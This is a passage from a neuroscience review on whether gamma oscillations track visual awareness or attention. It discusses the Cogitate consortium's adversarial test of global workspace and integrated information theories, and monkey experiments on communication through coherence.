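Aru and colleagues consider this gamma a prerequisite of awareness. They think it reflects processing in the visual cortex that makes a stimulus more likely to be seen but can also happen unconsciously. They point out that local gamma responses to stimuli occur even under anaesthesia. Pitts and colleagues consider the gamma they measured a consequence of awareness, because it depended on the task.

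Each team varied something the other held constant. Every photograph in Aru and colleagues' experiment was relevant to the task, so gamma that depends only on relevance would have been equal in all their conditions. Pitts and colleagues' squares were equally clear in all three phases, so gamma that depends only on the strength of the evidence could not have changed between phases. That gamma should also have been higher for squares than for random lines in every phase, but Pitts and colleagues found no difference until the squares became relevant. The results most likely differ because the teams measured different signals.

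| Experiment | Recording | Band | What gamma did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts and colleagues | Scalp EEG | 30–40 Hz | Power rose for task-relevant shapes |
| Melloni and colleagues | Scalp EEG | 50–57 Hz | Synchrony rose for seen words; power did not differ |
| Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues | Electrodes in monkey prefrontal cortex | Above 50 Hz | Power followed the image seen |
| Aru and colleagues | Electrodes on human visual cortex | 70–150 Hz | Power followed picture quality |
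| Perry | MEG | 50–90 Hz | Power followed the evidence for a face |

Aru and colleagues recorded a broadband signal and suspected that their weaker effects at 30 to 70 Hz belonged to the same process. If the signal reflected local firing, as broadband gamma often does, it should increase when a picture is clearer. Pitts and colleagues' participants may have had this broadband response to every square without the scalp electrodes detecting it. The response the electrodes detected at 30 to 40 Hz may be a separate process that depends on the task. If so, one gamma signal comes before awareness and another comes after it or accompanies attention. This is only a hypothesis until someone varies picture quality and task relevance in the same patients.

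Perry's result does not fit neatly into a division between broadband and narrowband gamma. He believes his signal was a true oscillation because it had a fairly narrow peak, but he cannot be certain. If he is right, the strength of the evidence affects both narrowband and broadband gamma.

Perry suggests that the studies could also be reconciled if gamma follows awareness that something is present but not awareness of what it is. In his experiment, as in those of Aru and of Pitts, people always saw something on the screen but did not always see a meaningful shape in it. Most of the studies that linked gamma to awareness, including Wyart and Tallon-Baudry's experiment with faint gratings, instead tested whether people noticed a stimulus at all. This distinction does not fully separate the two groups, though, because several of the studies he lists used masks, and people in such experiments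 see the mask on every trial.

He also considers whether gamma could be necessary for awareness but not sufficient. He thinks this may mean only that people cannot see a face unless the area that processes faces is active, and that gamma is a sign of this activity. Much the same is true of an area's blood flow or firing rate.

These objections apply to gamma power. Neither Aru and colleagues nor Perry measured synchrony between distant areas, and Aru's electrodes covered too little of the brain to do so. Melloni and colleagues also found no difference in power between seen and unseen words, so their claim about synchrony is compatible with the later results. Aru and colleagues therefore still regard interaction between areas as a viable candidate for a sign of awareness. It would have to pass the test they applied to power, so synchrony should rise when a picture becomes easier to see, whether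 because the picture has less noise or because the viewer has seen it before.

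## Synchrony in the 2025 joint test of two theories of consciousness

Aru and colleagues measured gamma power, as did Perry, so their results left open whether synchrony between distant brain areas accompanies awareness. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories formed to test rival theories of consciousness, included this question in a large experiment. Proponents of two theories agreed in advance on the design, what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

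Some members of the consortium had worked on gamma before. Lucia Melloni, who ran the 2007 experiment on masked words, led the project with Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts. Christof Koch, co-author of the 40-Hz hypothesis, took part as a proponent of one of the theories.

### Which areas should synchronize, and for how long

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) is the version of global workspace theory that names the brain areas involved. It holds that a percept becomes conscious when neurons with long connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex, amplify it and spread it to other areas. Its proponents therefore predicted synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and whichever area at the back of the brain specializes in what the person sees, such as the fusiform face area for faces. They expected brief synchrony in the gamma or beta band, between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after an image appeared.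 Beta matters here because the prediction draws on Gaillard and colleagues, who found more beta synchrony for visible words.

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents think the network with the highest phi lies mainly at the back of the cortex. Someone who sees a face also sees its contours and where it is. According to IIT, neurons that respond to faces must therefore be causally bound to neurons in V1 and V2 that respond to the contours, and this binding should appear as synchrony. Its proponents expected gamma synchrony between V1/V2 and specialized areas, such as those that respond to faces, for as long as the person sees the image. They chose gamma because it is closely linked to spiking, which the theory treats as part of the physical basis of consciousness.

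In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), both sides accepted that their predictions should hold whether or not the image mattered to the task. Both theories are about the correlate of consciousness itself, so a result that depended on the task would fit neither.

Gamma oscillations are not part of either theory's core claims. IIT defines phi in terms of causes and effects, and synchrony is only a likely sign of them. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could respond to a failed prediction by revising their account of the brain and keeping the theory's core. The experiment is therefore a better test of claims about synchrony than of either theory as a whole.

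### Images that everyone could see

The images were faces, objects, letters and made-up letter-like symbols ("false fonts"). They appeared one at a time at the centre of the screen, clearly visible, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Each category had 20 examples, each shown from the front, left and right.

At the start of each block, participants learned which two targets to look for, either a particular face and a particular object or a particular letter and a particular false font. A non-target face was therefore task-relevant in the first kind of block, because participants had to check it against the target, and irrelevant in the second. In a separate experiment with a surprise memory test, the team confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant images too.

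The consortium tested 256 people: 120 with functional MRI (fMRI), 102 with MEG and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. After excluding unusable data, the researchers developed their analyses on data from about a third of the MEG and fMRI participants and reported results from the rest, 65 for MEG and 73 for fMRI. They had usable recordings from 32 of the patients and did not divide this group.

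### Measuring synchrony by phase

The main measure of synchrony, which the two sides had agreed on in advance, was pairwise phase consistency (PPC). If $\theta_j$ is the phase difference between two sites on trial $j$, and there are $N$ trials, then

$$\mathrm{PPC} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k) = \frac{N C^2-1}{N-1}$$

where $C$ is the measure of coherence defined earlier. PPC compares the phase difference on every trial with that on every other trial. It is 1 if the difference never changes and averages 0 if it varies at random. $C$ doesn't have this second property, because a few random arrows rarely cancel completely. A patient saw 80 irrelevant faces, about 53 of them for 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, the durations used in this analysis. With 53 trials, two unrelated sites would have a $C$ of about 0.12 on average.

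The researchers then calculated how much higher PPC was for the preferred category. For a site that responds most to faces, they compared trials with faces to trials with objects. This removes anything that happens equally for every image, such as a general response to something appearing, so the test could not detect synchrony that is equally strong for everything a person sees. The early synchrony that Melloni and colleagues found for visible words in 2007 might be of that general kind, so the experiment does not contradict their finding.

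Neither prediction succeeded on this measure. In the patients, synchrony between the specialized sites and V1/V2 depended on the category, but it occurred at 2 to 25 Hz and ended within 0.75 seconds. The researchers found no category-specific synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the time window GNWT's proponents had specified. In the MEG data, face-selective areas synchronized with both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex, but again early and only at 2 to 25 Hz.

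Most of this low-frequency synchrony came from the evoked response. If two areas each respond at a fixed delay after an image appears, their phases will line up on every trial even if the areas never exchange a signal. A face-selective area also responds more strongly to faces, and the stronger signal can raise PPC without any change in coupling.

Ferrante and colleagues used Bayes factors to test whether their failure to find gamma synchrony was evidence that it was absent. The Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the data are if there is no effect than if there is one, and researchers usually count a value above 3 as substantial support for no effect. For the patients, the values were 1.15 to 4.9 for links with V1/V2 and 2.62 to 5.32 for links with the prefrontal cortex. They describe the V1/V2 values as supporting the absence of an effect, but a value of 1.15 is almost no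 evidence either way. All the MEG values for gamma were above 3, but a Bayes factor cannot distinguish an absent signal from one that MEG does not pick up.

### Measuring synchrony by power

Noise easily disturbs estimates of phase when an electrode or sensor sums the activity of many neurons. Ferrante and colleagues therefore added an exploratory analysis of dynamic functional connectivity (DFC), which measures how much knowing the power at one site reduces uncertainty about the power at another. They removed the evoked response before calculating DFC.

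This gave a more positive result. In the patients, power at face-selective and object-selective sites was linked to power in the prefrontal cortex, in the gamma band and at the predicted time. Object-selective sites were also linked to V1/V2, mostly in gamma, but only briefly.

| Measure | Recording | Link with V1/V2 | Link with prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase, agreed in advance | Intracranial | Under 0.75 s, 2–25 Hz | None in the predicted window |
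| Phase, agreed in advance | MEG | Early, 2–25 Hz, face-selective areas | Early, 2–25 Hz, face-selective areas |
| Power, exploratory | Intracranial | Brief, mostly gamma, object-selective sites | Gamma, in the predicted window, face- and object-selective sites |
| Power, exploratory | MEG | Brief, below 25 Hz, face-selective areas | Brief, below 25 Hz, face-selective areas |

Ferrante and colleagues call the results in the patients consistent with GNWT. But linked power is weak evidence of communication through gamma rhythms, since it can occur without gamma coherence. The analysis also included frequencies up to 180 Hz, where power may reflect only local firing. The result may mean only that the prefrontal cortex is more active when the face-selective cortex is. That would still interest proponents of GNWT, who expect information to reach the prefrontal cortex, but it does not show that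 gamma carries it there.

The abstract's phrase "content-specific synchronization between frontal and early visual areas" is easy to misread. The researchers measured how the specialized areas were linked to the frontal cortex and to the early visual areas, but not how the frontal and early visual areas were linked to each other. The only frontal link found in gamma came from the exploratory measure.

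The third measure was functional MRI, recorded in 70 participants. Activity in the fusiform face area was more closely linked to V1/V2, the inferior frontal gyrus (part of the prefrontal cortex) and part of the parietal cortex when people saw faces than when they saw objects. The object-selective area showed no such pattern. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which changes over seconds, so it cannot show whether a link involves gamma or how long it lasts within a trial.

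### Images that did not matter to the task

All the phase and power results above come from trials in which the image was irrelevant, so the power link between face-selective areas and the prefrontal cortex was present when participants were looking for letters. To compare the two tasks, the researchers examined power at 70 to 120 Hz over the first half second, electrode by electrode. Face-selective sites were linked to the inferior frontal gyrus and to V2 in both tasks. The V2 result is less secure because the overall analysis had found few links between face-selective sites and V1/V2.

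These links therefore depended less on the task than the 30 to 40 Hz gamma power in the experiments by Pitts and colleagues, which clearly increased only when shapes were relevant. The measures and frequency bands are too different for one result to overturn the other. Task relevance may also have had some influence, since a person looking for a letter still has to recognize that a face is not one. Ferrante and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that participants engaged to some extent with the category of irrelevant images.

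Spatial attention could also explain the synchrony, because every image appeared alone at the centre of gaze. Ferrante and colleagues describe the images as fully attended and consider this a strength, since a theory's proponents cannot blame a failed prediction on a weak stimulus. But it also means that the experiment cannot separate attention from awareness, so synchrony that persists when the task changes could accompany either one.

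### Seeing that outlasts synchrony

Participants saw every image, so the experiment could not show whether synchrony is greater for seen images than for unseen ones. An unseen face might have produced the same synchrony. But because the images were shown for different durations, the experiment could test whether synchrony lasts as long as the experience does, which earlier comparisons of seen and unseen stimuli had mostly not tested.

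The protocol reasonably assumes that people keep seeing a clear, isolated image for as long as it is on the screen, since nothing competed with the image and the researchers tracked participants' eyes. The category-specific phase synchrony with V1/V2 ended within 0.75 seconds, although the images in the analysis lasted 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. If such synchrony were necessary for continuing to see a face, it should have lasted longer.

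Brief synchrony is less of a problem for GNWT, whose proponents expect the workspace to be active mainly when the content of consciousness changes. It also fits Crick and Koch's later view that an established coalition of neurons may not need synchrony. Synchrony may instead follow attention. A new image attracts attention, which may fade after half a second if the image is irrelevant, even though the person still sees it. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure how attention changed during each trial.

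### How proponents of the theories responded

Ferrante and colleagues see the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex as the most direct challenge to IIT. For GNWT, they put more weight on a failed prediction about prefrontal activity when an image disappears, a prediction that did not concern synchrony.

IIT's proponents accept that the data did not confirm their prediction, but they dispute how well the experiment tested it. Their best argument is that only 12 of the patients' electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and that the V1/V2 analysis of power used data from only four patients. They also object that the final analysis included sites that were active for only part of the time, although the original plan required sites that stayed active. Ferrante and colleagues had relaxed this requirement because there were so few electrodes, and they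 report similar results with active electrodes alone.

The proponents make a similar objection to the MEG analysis. The researchers selected signals by the overall response to images, not by gamma activity, so they may have mixed areas that became more active with areas that became less active. If so, the high Bayes factors from MEG are weak evidence about the areas relevant to IIT.

They also suggest that they may have predicted the wrong frequency, because V1/V2 did synchronize with the specialized areas at 2 to 25 Hz. But this gives the prediction little support, since that synchrony was also brief and came mostly from the evoked response. Their last explanation is that microsaccades, which became more frequent after about half a second, hid the synchrony. Each one moves the image slightly on the retina, so different neurons in V1 and V2 would respond to the same contour, and synchrony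 might pass to neurons far from any electrode. This is plausible, but checking it would require much denser recordings.

Dehaene (2026), the leading proponent of GNWT, defended the role of the prefrontal cortex in a lecture at the Collège de France. He cited recordings made during binocular rivalry, in which eye movements revealed the perceived direction of motion without any report. Prefrontal neurons that preferred upward or downward motion switched on and off as the perceived direction changed. This is evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents what is seen, but it doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex synchronizes with visual areas.

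*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, notes that GNWT's proponents have also published their own reading of the data, but argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements. This is a fair point about synchrony, because in the same patient recordings the phase measure gave GNWT no support and the power measure gave it some.

### Further tests

The consortium has made the recordings public, so other researchers can reanalyse them. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) describes the MEG data and the simultaneously recorded EEG, which the 2025 paper did not report. These data could show whether the low-frequency synchrony still appears when the signals are chosen differently, but they cannot make up for the small number of electrodes in V1 and V2.

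Animal experiments might provide a better test. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice. The researchers intend to measure phase consistency between higher and lower sensory areas for as long as a stimulus is shown, which IIT's proponents say the patients' electrodes could not do properly. Koch and IIT's originator, Giulio Tononi, are co-authors, so it would be harder for them to dismiss a second failure as a problem of method.

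The 2023 protocol also included a second human experiment that would compare seen with unseen images of equal physical strength. The researchers would make some images invisible by drawing attention away from them. The experiment could show whether synchrony differs between seen and unseen images, but attention would differ too, so a positive result would not show whether synchrony follows awareness or attention.

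## Attention in monkey visual cortex and the theory of communication through coherence

Researchers who recorded from monkeys began studying gamma oscillations because of a problem about attention rather than awareness. A neuron in V1 responds only to stimuli in a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Neurons in V4, further along the visual pathway, combine the output of many V1 neurons and have much larger receptive fields, which often contain several objects.

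Suppose a V4 neuron fires strongly for a red bar and weakly for a green one, and both bars are in its receptive field. When the monkey attends to the red bar, the neuron fires roughly as if the green bar were not there. When the monkey attends to the green bar, the neuron fires weakly, although the red bar is still on the screen. The wiring of the cortex cannot change that fast, so attention must temporarily give one set of inputs more influence over the neuron than the other.

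Stronger firing by the V1 neurons that respond to the attended bar cannot explain such a complete switch, because attention changes firing rates in early visual areas too little. For a single high-contrast stimulus, attention often does not raise firing rates at all. Synchrony is another way to strengthen an input, because spikes have more effect when they arrive together.

### Stronger gamma in V4 for the attended stimulus

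Pascal Fries, John Reynolds and colleagues tested this idea in 2001 with two macaques. Each monkey kept its eyes on a central spot while two moving gratings appeared, one inside the receptive fields of the V4 neurons near the electrodes and one outside them. A cue indicated which grating to attend to, and the monkey had to release a bar when that grating's white stripes turned faintly yellow. On half the trials the other grating changed colour too, and the monkey had to ignore that change. The monkeys were correct on 83 to 87% of trials.

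The team measured spike-field coherence, which is 1 if the spikes at one electrode always occur at the same phase of the local field potential at another, and 0 if the two are unrelated. They compared trials in which the monkey attended to the grating inside the receptive fields with trials in which it attended to the other grating. The table gives the median changes with attention.

| Period | Coherence at low frequencies | Gamma coherence | Firing rate |
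|---|---|---|---|
| Last second before the gratings appeared | −51% | +10% (35–60 Hz) | No significant change |
| 50–150 ms after they appeared | −8% | +16% (40–90 Hz) | No significant change |
| From 300 ms until a colour change | −23% | +19% (35–60 Hz) | +16% |

Gamma coherence was higher with attention in 167 of 207 pairs of recording sites during the last period. The early increase in gamma is more informative. It came about 300 ms before attention had any sustained effect on firing rates, so it cannot be a side effect of the recorded V4 neurons firing more.

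Both gratings had full contrast, so the monkeys could presumably see both, yet gamma was stronger for the one they attended to. The experiment did not measure what the monkeys saw, but visibility is unlikely to explain the difference.

Field potentials mix the activity of many cells, so *The Effects of Visual Stimulation and Selective Visual Attention* (Fries, Womelsdorf and colleagues, 2008) compared spikes in V4 directly with other spikes. Attention again increased gamma synchrony, and it reduced synchrony at 9 to 11 Hz before the stimulus appeared. In another V4 experiment, the size of the gamma effect predicted how much faster attention made the monkeys respond.

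These experiments show that V4 neurons fire more synchronously in response to an attended stimulus, which may give that stimulus an advantage in the next area, the inferior temporal cortex. They don't test how a V4 neuron selects between inputs, because its receptive field never contained more than one grating. Attention also improves performance when there is only one stimulus, and *Attention Configures Synchronization Within Local Neuronal Networks* (Drebitz, Haag and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it does so by adjusting the coupling among neurons within V4. To study selection, researchers have to record from V4 and from two competing groups of its inputs.

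### Two stimuli and one V4 site

In *Attentional Stimulus Selection through Selective Synchronization between Monkey Visual Areas*, Bosman, Schoffelen and colleagues (2012) placed a grid of electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex. They showed two stimuli, and the monkey had to attend to one of them. The stimuli activated separate sites in V1 but drove the same V4 site equally strongly. The V4 site synchronized at 60 to 80 Hz mainly with the V1 site that responded to the attended stimulus.

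Bosman and colleagues also found that gamma at the V1 site for the attended stimulus peaked at a frequency 2 to 3 Hz higher than at the site for the ignored one, and 4 to 6 Hz higher than in V4. When they tested whether past activity at one site helped to predict activity at another, they found that gamma influences ran mostly from V1 to V4.

Iris Grothe and a team at the University of Bremen used a similar design with two other macaques and electrodes inside the cortex. Two small stimuli drove separate groups of V1 neurons but the same group of V4 neurons. The V4 group showed high gamma-band phase coherence with the V1 group driven by the attended stimulus and, at the same time, low coherence with the V1 group driven by the ignored one. When the monkey attended to the other stimulus, the pattern reversed.

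The agreement between two laboratories is good evidence that attention changes gamma coherence between V1 and V4. The sites, stimuli and connections were the same in both attention conditions, so anatomy alone cannot explain the change. Attention also affects coupling over longer distances. In *High-frequency, long-range coupling between prefrontal and visual cortex during attention*, Gregoriou, Gotts and colleagues (2009) recorded from V4 and the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements and attention. When a monkey attended to a stimulus in the receptive fields of both sites, the rhythms at the two sites became more strongly coupled, particularly at gamma frequencies.

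### How phase could select an input

Fries proposed communication through coherence to explain such selection in 2005 and revised the theory in 2015. Lisitsyn (2020) notes that researchers also call the mechanism routing by synchrony.

The theory builds on the inhibition that produces gamma. Pyramidal cells respond well to input only in the short interval after one round of this inhibition wears off and before the next begins. A group of neurons is therefore more or less sensitive to its inputs depending on the phase of its own gamma rhythm.

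The effect of an input then depends on when it arrives. If the sending neurons also fire in gamma bursts, the bursts have a large effect when they regularly reach the receiver in its sensitive interval and almost none when they regularly arrive during inhibition. Input with no fixed phase relation to the receiver arrives at all phases and has an intermediate effect.

For this to favour the attended stimulus, the receiver's rhythm has to lock to the attended input rather than its competitor. In Fries's 2015 version, attention makes the gamma rhythm of the attended group stronger and slightly faster. A strong burst from V1 excites pyramidal cells and interneurons in V4, and the inhibition that follows starts a new V4 cycle. If the V1 and V4 rhythms have similar frequencies, this inhibition wears off just as the next burst from the same V1 group is due. Bursts from the competing V1 group follow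 a different rhythm, so many of them arrive during the inhibition.

*Phase-locking patterns underlying effective communication in exact firing rate models* analyses this step mathematically. In its model network, inputs somewhat faster than the receiver's rhythm arrived well before the inhibition and had a strong effect, while inputs at nearly the same frequency partly coincided with the inhibition and had a weaker effect. This would fit the result of Bosman and colleagues, since the rhythm at the V1 site for the attended stimulus was slightly faster than the rhythm in V4.

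### How large the effect could be

A simple formula shows how much selection the mechanism could provide. Suppose a spike that arrives when the receiver is at phase $\phi$ has its effect multiplied by a gain of

$$g(\phi) = 1 + m\cos\phi$$

The most sensitive moment of the cycle is $\phi = 0$, and $m$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the rhythm changes the receiver's sensitivity. For $n$ spikes arriving at phases $\phi_1$ to $\phi_n$, the average gain is

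$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(1+m\cos\phi_j\right) = 1 + mR\cos d$$

Here $R$ is the locking strength and $d$ is the mean phase of arrival. They are the length and angle of the average arrow, as in the definition of $C$, but with one arrow per spike. The second step holds because the average of $\cos\phi_j$ is the horizontal part of that arrow, $R\cos d$.

With $m = 0.8$, the results for an attended input that arrives at the best phase and an ignored input that arrives half a cycle later are:

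| Locking strength $R$ | Gain of attended input ($d = 0°$) | Gain of ignored input ($d = 180°$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.2 |

Phase alone could almost shut out the ignored stimulus if locking were perfect, but weak locking gives the attended stimulus an advantage of only about 17%. If the ignored input has no fixed phase relation to the receiver, its average gain is 1 for any $m$, so a perfectly locked attended input has at most a 1.8-fold advantage when $m = 0.8$.

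Communication through coherence requires accurate timing. A 60-Hz cycle lasts about 17 ms, so a perfectly locked input that arrives 5 ms from the best moment has a mean phase of 108 degrees. Its gain is 0.75, lower than that of an input with no rhythm.

The theory's plausibility therefore depends on the value of $R$ in a working brain, which researchers can't infer from the coherence between two field potentials. The electrodes may pick up many neurons that aren't involved in the transmission, which would make $R$ look too small. Field potentials can also be coherent when the spikes that carry the signal are barely locked.

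A small advantage for the attended input may be enough if something amplifies it. Fries and colleagues suggested in 2001 that synchronized input from V4 might excite interneurons in the next area, which would then inhibit the cells receiving input about the distractor. If three successive stages each gave the attended input an advantage of 17%, the total advantage would be about 60%. But if such amplification is needed, competition between neurons accounts for much of the selection, and gamma phase only biases the competition toward the attended input.

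### Gamma forwards, slower rhythms back

Signals take several milliseconds to travel between areas, which is a problem if one gamma rhythm has to carry signals in both directions. If the delay is 6 ms, both areas oscillate at 60 Hz, and V4 lags V1 by 6 ms, bursts from V1 arrive when V4 is most sensitive. But bursts from V4 reach V1 12 ms after V1 is most sensitive. That is 0.72 of a cycle, where the formula gives a gain of 0.85 for perfect locking and $m = 0.8$.

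In the 2015 version of the theory, Fries proposed that gamma mainly serves forward signals, from areas nearer the eye to areas further on, while alpha and beta rhythms at about 8 to 20 Hz mainly serve feedback. He also proposed that feedback controls the forward gamma, so a goal represented in higher areas could determine which V1 group's signals get through.

The recordings of Bosman and colleagues support this assignment, because the gamma influences in them ran mostly forwards. Recordings from different depths of V1, V2 and V4 also support it. They show a strong gamma peak at about 40 to 60 Hz in the superficial layers, where most forward connections begin, and almost no gamma in the deep layers, which send many of the feedback connections. In the deep layers of V1 and V2, coherence between spikes and field potentials is strongest at about 10 Hz.

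The result of Gregoriou and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that gamma carries feedforward signals. The frontal eye field is well placed to send attention signals back to V4, so gamma coupling between the two areas suggests either that feedback can also use gamma or that the signals were travelling forwards from V4. The link between gamma and feedforward signalling is probably a tendency and not a rule.

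### Coherence as a by-product of communication

The recordings in monkeys are correlational, and coherence can arise between two areas even if phase has no effect on how well signals pass. In 2021, Schneider and colleagues argued that much of the coherence between cortical areas arises this way. A receiving area's field potential reflects the currents at its synapses, including those that the sender's spikes produce. If the sender is rhythmic, part of the receiver's field potential will be a delayed copy of the sender's rhythm. The two signals will then be coherent even if the receiver's neurons have no gamma rhythm of their own.

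The basic argument takes one line of algebra. Let the receiver's signal $r$ be a copy of the sender's signal $s$, scaled by the strength of the connection $w$, plus independent noise $n$, so that $r = ws + n$. If $S$ is the sender's gamma power and $N$ the power of the noise, the squared coherence between the two signals is

$$\text{coherence}^2 = \frac{w^2S}{w^2S+N}$$

The numerator is the part of the receiver's gamma power that came from the sender, and the denominator is all of it. The formula contains no term for the receiver's sensitivity at different phases, but coherence still changes when any of the three quantities does:

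| Change | $w$ | $S$ | $N$ | Squared coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Sender's gamma power doubles | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Connection becomes 41% stronger | 0.42 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Noise in the receiver halves | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

An experimenter who measured only coherence could not distinguish these last three cases from one another or from a real change in phase alignment.

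The correction for power in coherence measures does not fully answer this objection. It removes the effect of the signals' overall size, which is why Fries's 2001 team described their spike-field coherence as immune to changes in firing rate and field-potential power. But it does not remove the effect of a better signal-to-noise ratio, because a stronger rhythm in the sender makes up a larger share of what the receiver's electrode picks up.

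The simplest by-product account, in which attention raises the sender's gamma power, doesn't explain the 2012 results well. According to *Spatial attention modulates visual gamma oscillations across the human ventral stream*, recordings in monkeys have mostly found no obvious effect of attention on gamma power in V1, as in the experiment by Bosman and colleagues. If $S$ was the same for the attended and the ignored stimulus, then $w$ or $N$ must have changed, or the phases must have become better aligned.

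A change in $w$ would mean that the attended V1 group had more influence on V4. But the theory is meant to explain this selection, and by the formula, greater influence would raise coherence whatever had caused it. For instance, feedback might make V4 cells more responsive to one set of synapses through some mechanism unrelated to gamma. Coherence would then increase because communication had improved, whereas the theory holds that coherence causes the improvement.

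Defenders of the theory also cite the finding that gamma power in two groups of neurons is most strongly correlated when the phase difference between them is near its usual value. This would be expected if phase controlled how well signals pass, but the additive model predicts it too. In that model, when the sender's contribution dominates the receiver's signal, the phase difference is close to its usual value and the two powers match, but when noise dominates, the phase difference wanders and the powers do not match.

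Spikes provide a better test than field potentials because they show whether neurons in the receiving area follow the rhythm. *Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* reports recordings from 311 single neurons in V1 and 397 in V4 while monkeys performed an attention task. Some V4 neurons locked to the gamma rhythm of the V1 field potential. Their average phase differed from that of the locked V1 neurons by 1.51 radians, about a quarter of a cycle or 4 ms at 60 Hz, which is roughly what a delay between the areas would produce. So the coherence does not come only from synaptic currents in the field potential. But V4 neurons would also lock to V1 if bursts from V1 made them fire and their own rhythm played no role.

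### Rhythms that change frequency

Two rhythms can keep a fixed phase relation only if they run at the same frequency for long enough. Ray and Maunsell showed in 2010 that this condition is hard to meet in V1. In alert macaques, gamma frequency increased with stimulus contrast and quickly followed changes in it. When contrast varied across a large stimulus, sites only 400 micrometres apart had different gamma frequencies. Ray and Maunsell concluded that gamma was a poor candidate for communication, at least in V1, and more likely to reflect the local interaction of excitation and inhibition.

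Natural scenes contain many contrasts, so one object could produce several gamma frequencies at once in V1. A V4 neuron that locked to the rhythm from one part of the object would drift in and out of phase with the rhythms from the other parts.

Lowet, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Input-Dependent Frequency Modulation of Cortical Gamma Oscillations Shapes Spatial Synchronization*, used network models to study what happens to synchrony under these conditions. The behaviour of coupled rhythms in general suggests that a difference in frequency need not prevent locking. If two rhythms would run $\Delta f$ apart on their own, and coupling of strength $K$ (also in Hz) pulls them together, the phase difference $\psi$ between them changes as

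$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = 2\pi\left(\Delta f - K\sin\psi\right)$$

The phase difference settles at a constant value, given by $\sin\psi = \Delta f/K$, if $\Delta f$ is no larger than $K$. With $K = 6$ Hz, rhythms that would run 3 Hz apart lock with a phase difference of 30 degrees, and those that would run 5 Hz apart lock at 56 degrees. Rhythms that would run 8 Hz apart do not lock, and their phase difference keeps changing.

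Different frequencies at different sites are therefore compatible with communication through coherence if the coupling is strong enough, but the phase difference then depends on contrast. Since gain depends on phase, a change in an object's contrast could make its signal pass more or less easily whether or not the monkey was attending to it. The routing mechanism would need some way to compensate for this effect.

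The same issue arises in the results of Bosman and colleagues. If V1 and V4 always ran 5 Hz apart, their phase difference would go through a full cycle every 200 ms. But the peaks are averages over rhythms that vary in frequency, and their bands overlap, so the two sites may run at the same frequency part of the time. In Fries's revised theory, a slower rhythm also resets gamma several times a second, so the phases never drift far apart.

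### Attention and gamma in V1

Attention can reduce gamma in V1, which poses a further problem. Chalk, Herrero and colleagues (2010), in *Attention Reduces Stimulus-Driven Gamma Frequency Oscillations and Spike Field Coherence in V1*, recorded from 258 sites in V1 of three macaques. The monkeys attended either to a bar in the neurons' receptive field or to a location elsewhere. Attention to the bar raised the neurons' firing rate, as expected, but lowered gamma power at 30 to 50 Hz. When the bar's contrast varied, attention also lowered spike-field coherence in that band. When its length varied, coherence fell mainly for short and medium-sized bars, and one monkey gave less consistent results.

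To check that their task was not the cause, Chalk and colleagues recorded from V4 in another monkey and found the usual increase in gamma power with attention. They then recorded from V1 and V4 at the same time in one of the original animals, at 48 sites in each area. Attention reduced spike-field coherence in V1, mainly at 30 to 40 Hz, and increased it in V4, mainly at 55 to 70 Hz. Differences between animals, stimuli or tasks cannot explain this contrast.

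Chalk and colleagues attribute the fall in V1 gamma to how a receptive field's surroundings affect its neurons. V1 gamma was strongest for long, high-contrast bars, which extend into the surroundings and recruit inhibition. Attention may weaken this inhibition, which would let the neurons fire more and reduce gamma. The fall in gamma would then be a by-product of weaker inhibition and would not directly help perception.

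The V1 result does not refute communication through coherence, which concerns the phase relation between areas rather than the amount of gamma in either. This result may even help to answer the by-product objection. If attention lowers gamma power in V1, the additive formula predicts lower coherence with V4 unless something else changes, but the 2012 experiments found higher coherence. This argument combines experiments with different monkeys and stimuli, so it needs to be tested by measuring both V1 power and V1–V4 coherence under the conditions that Chalk and colleagues used.

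The fall in V1 is harder to reconcile with the simpler idea that attention works by synchronizing the neurons that respond to the attended stimulus. Other recordings from V1 have found a slight increase or no change, so the effect probably depends on the stimulus. The evidence does not fit a theory in which attention always strengthens gamma, starting in V1.

In humans, attention does seem to raise gamma in early visual cortex. In a 2018 MEG experiment, Magazzini and Singh showed participants a large striped grating on one side of the screen and a thin vertical line on the other. A cue indicated which would tilt, and participants reported the direction of the tilt. The line produced almost no gamma, so they could compare the response to the same grating when participants attended to it and when they attended to the line.

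The analysis included 18 people. Attention to the grating increased gamma power at 30 to 70 Hz by 5 to 10% in V1 and V2. In the analysis over time, the increase was clearest at about 50 to 65 Hz and from 200 to 600 ms after the grating appeared. Gamma also increased in V4, but the researchers chose the V4 location because the effect was largest near it, and they acknowledge that this biases the test. People judged the grating correctly on 84% of trials and the line on 75%, so the tasks differed in difficulty, which may have affected how hard people concentrated.

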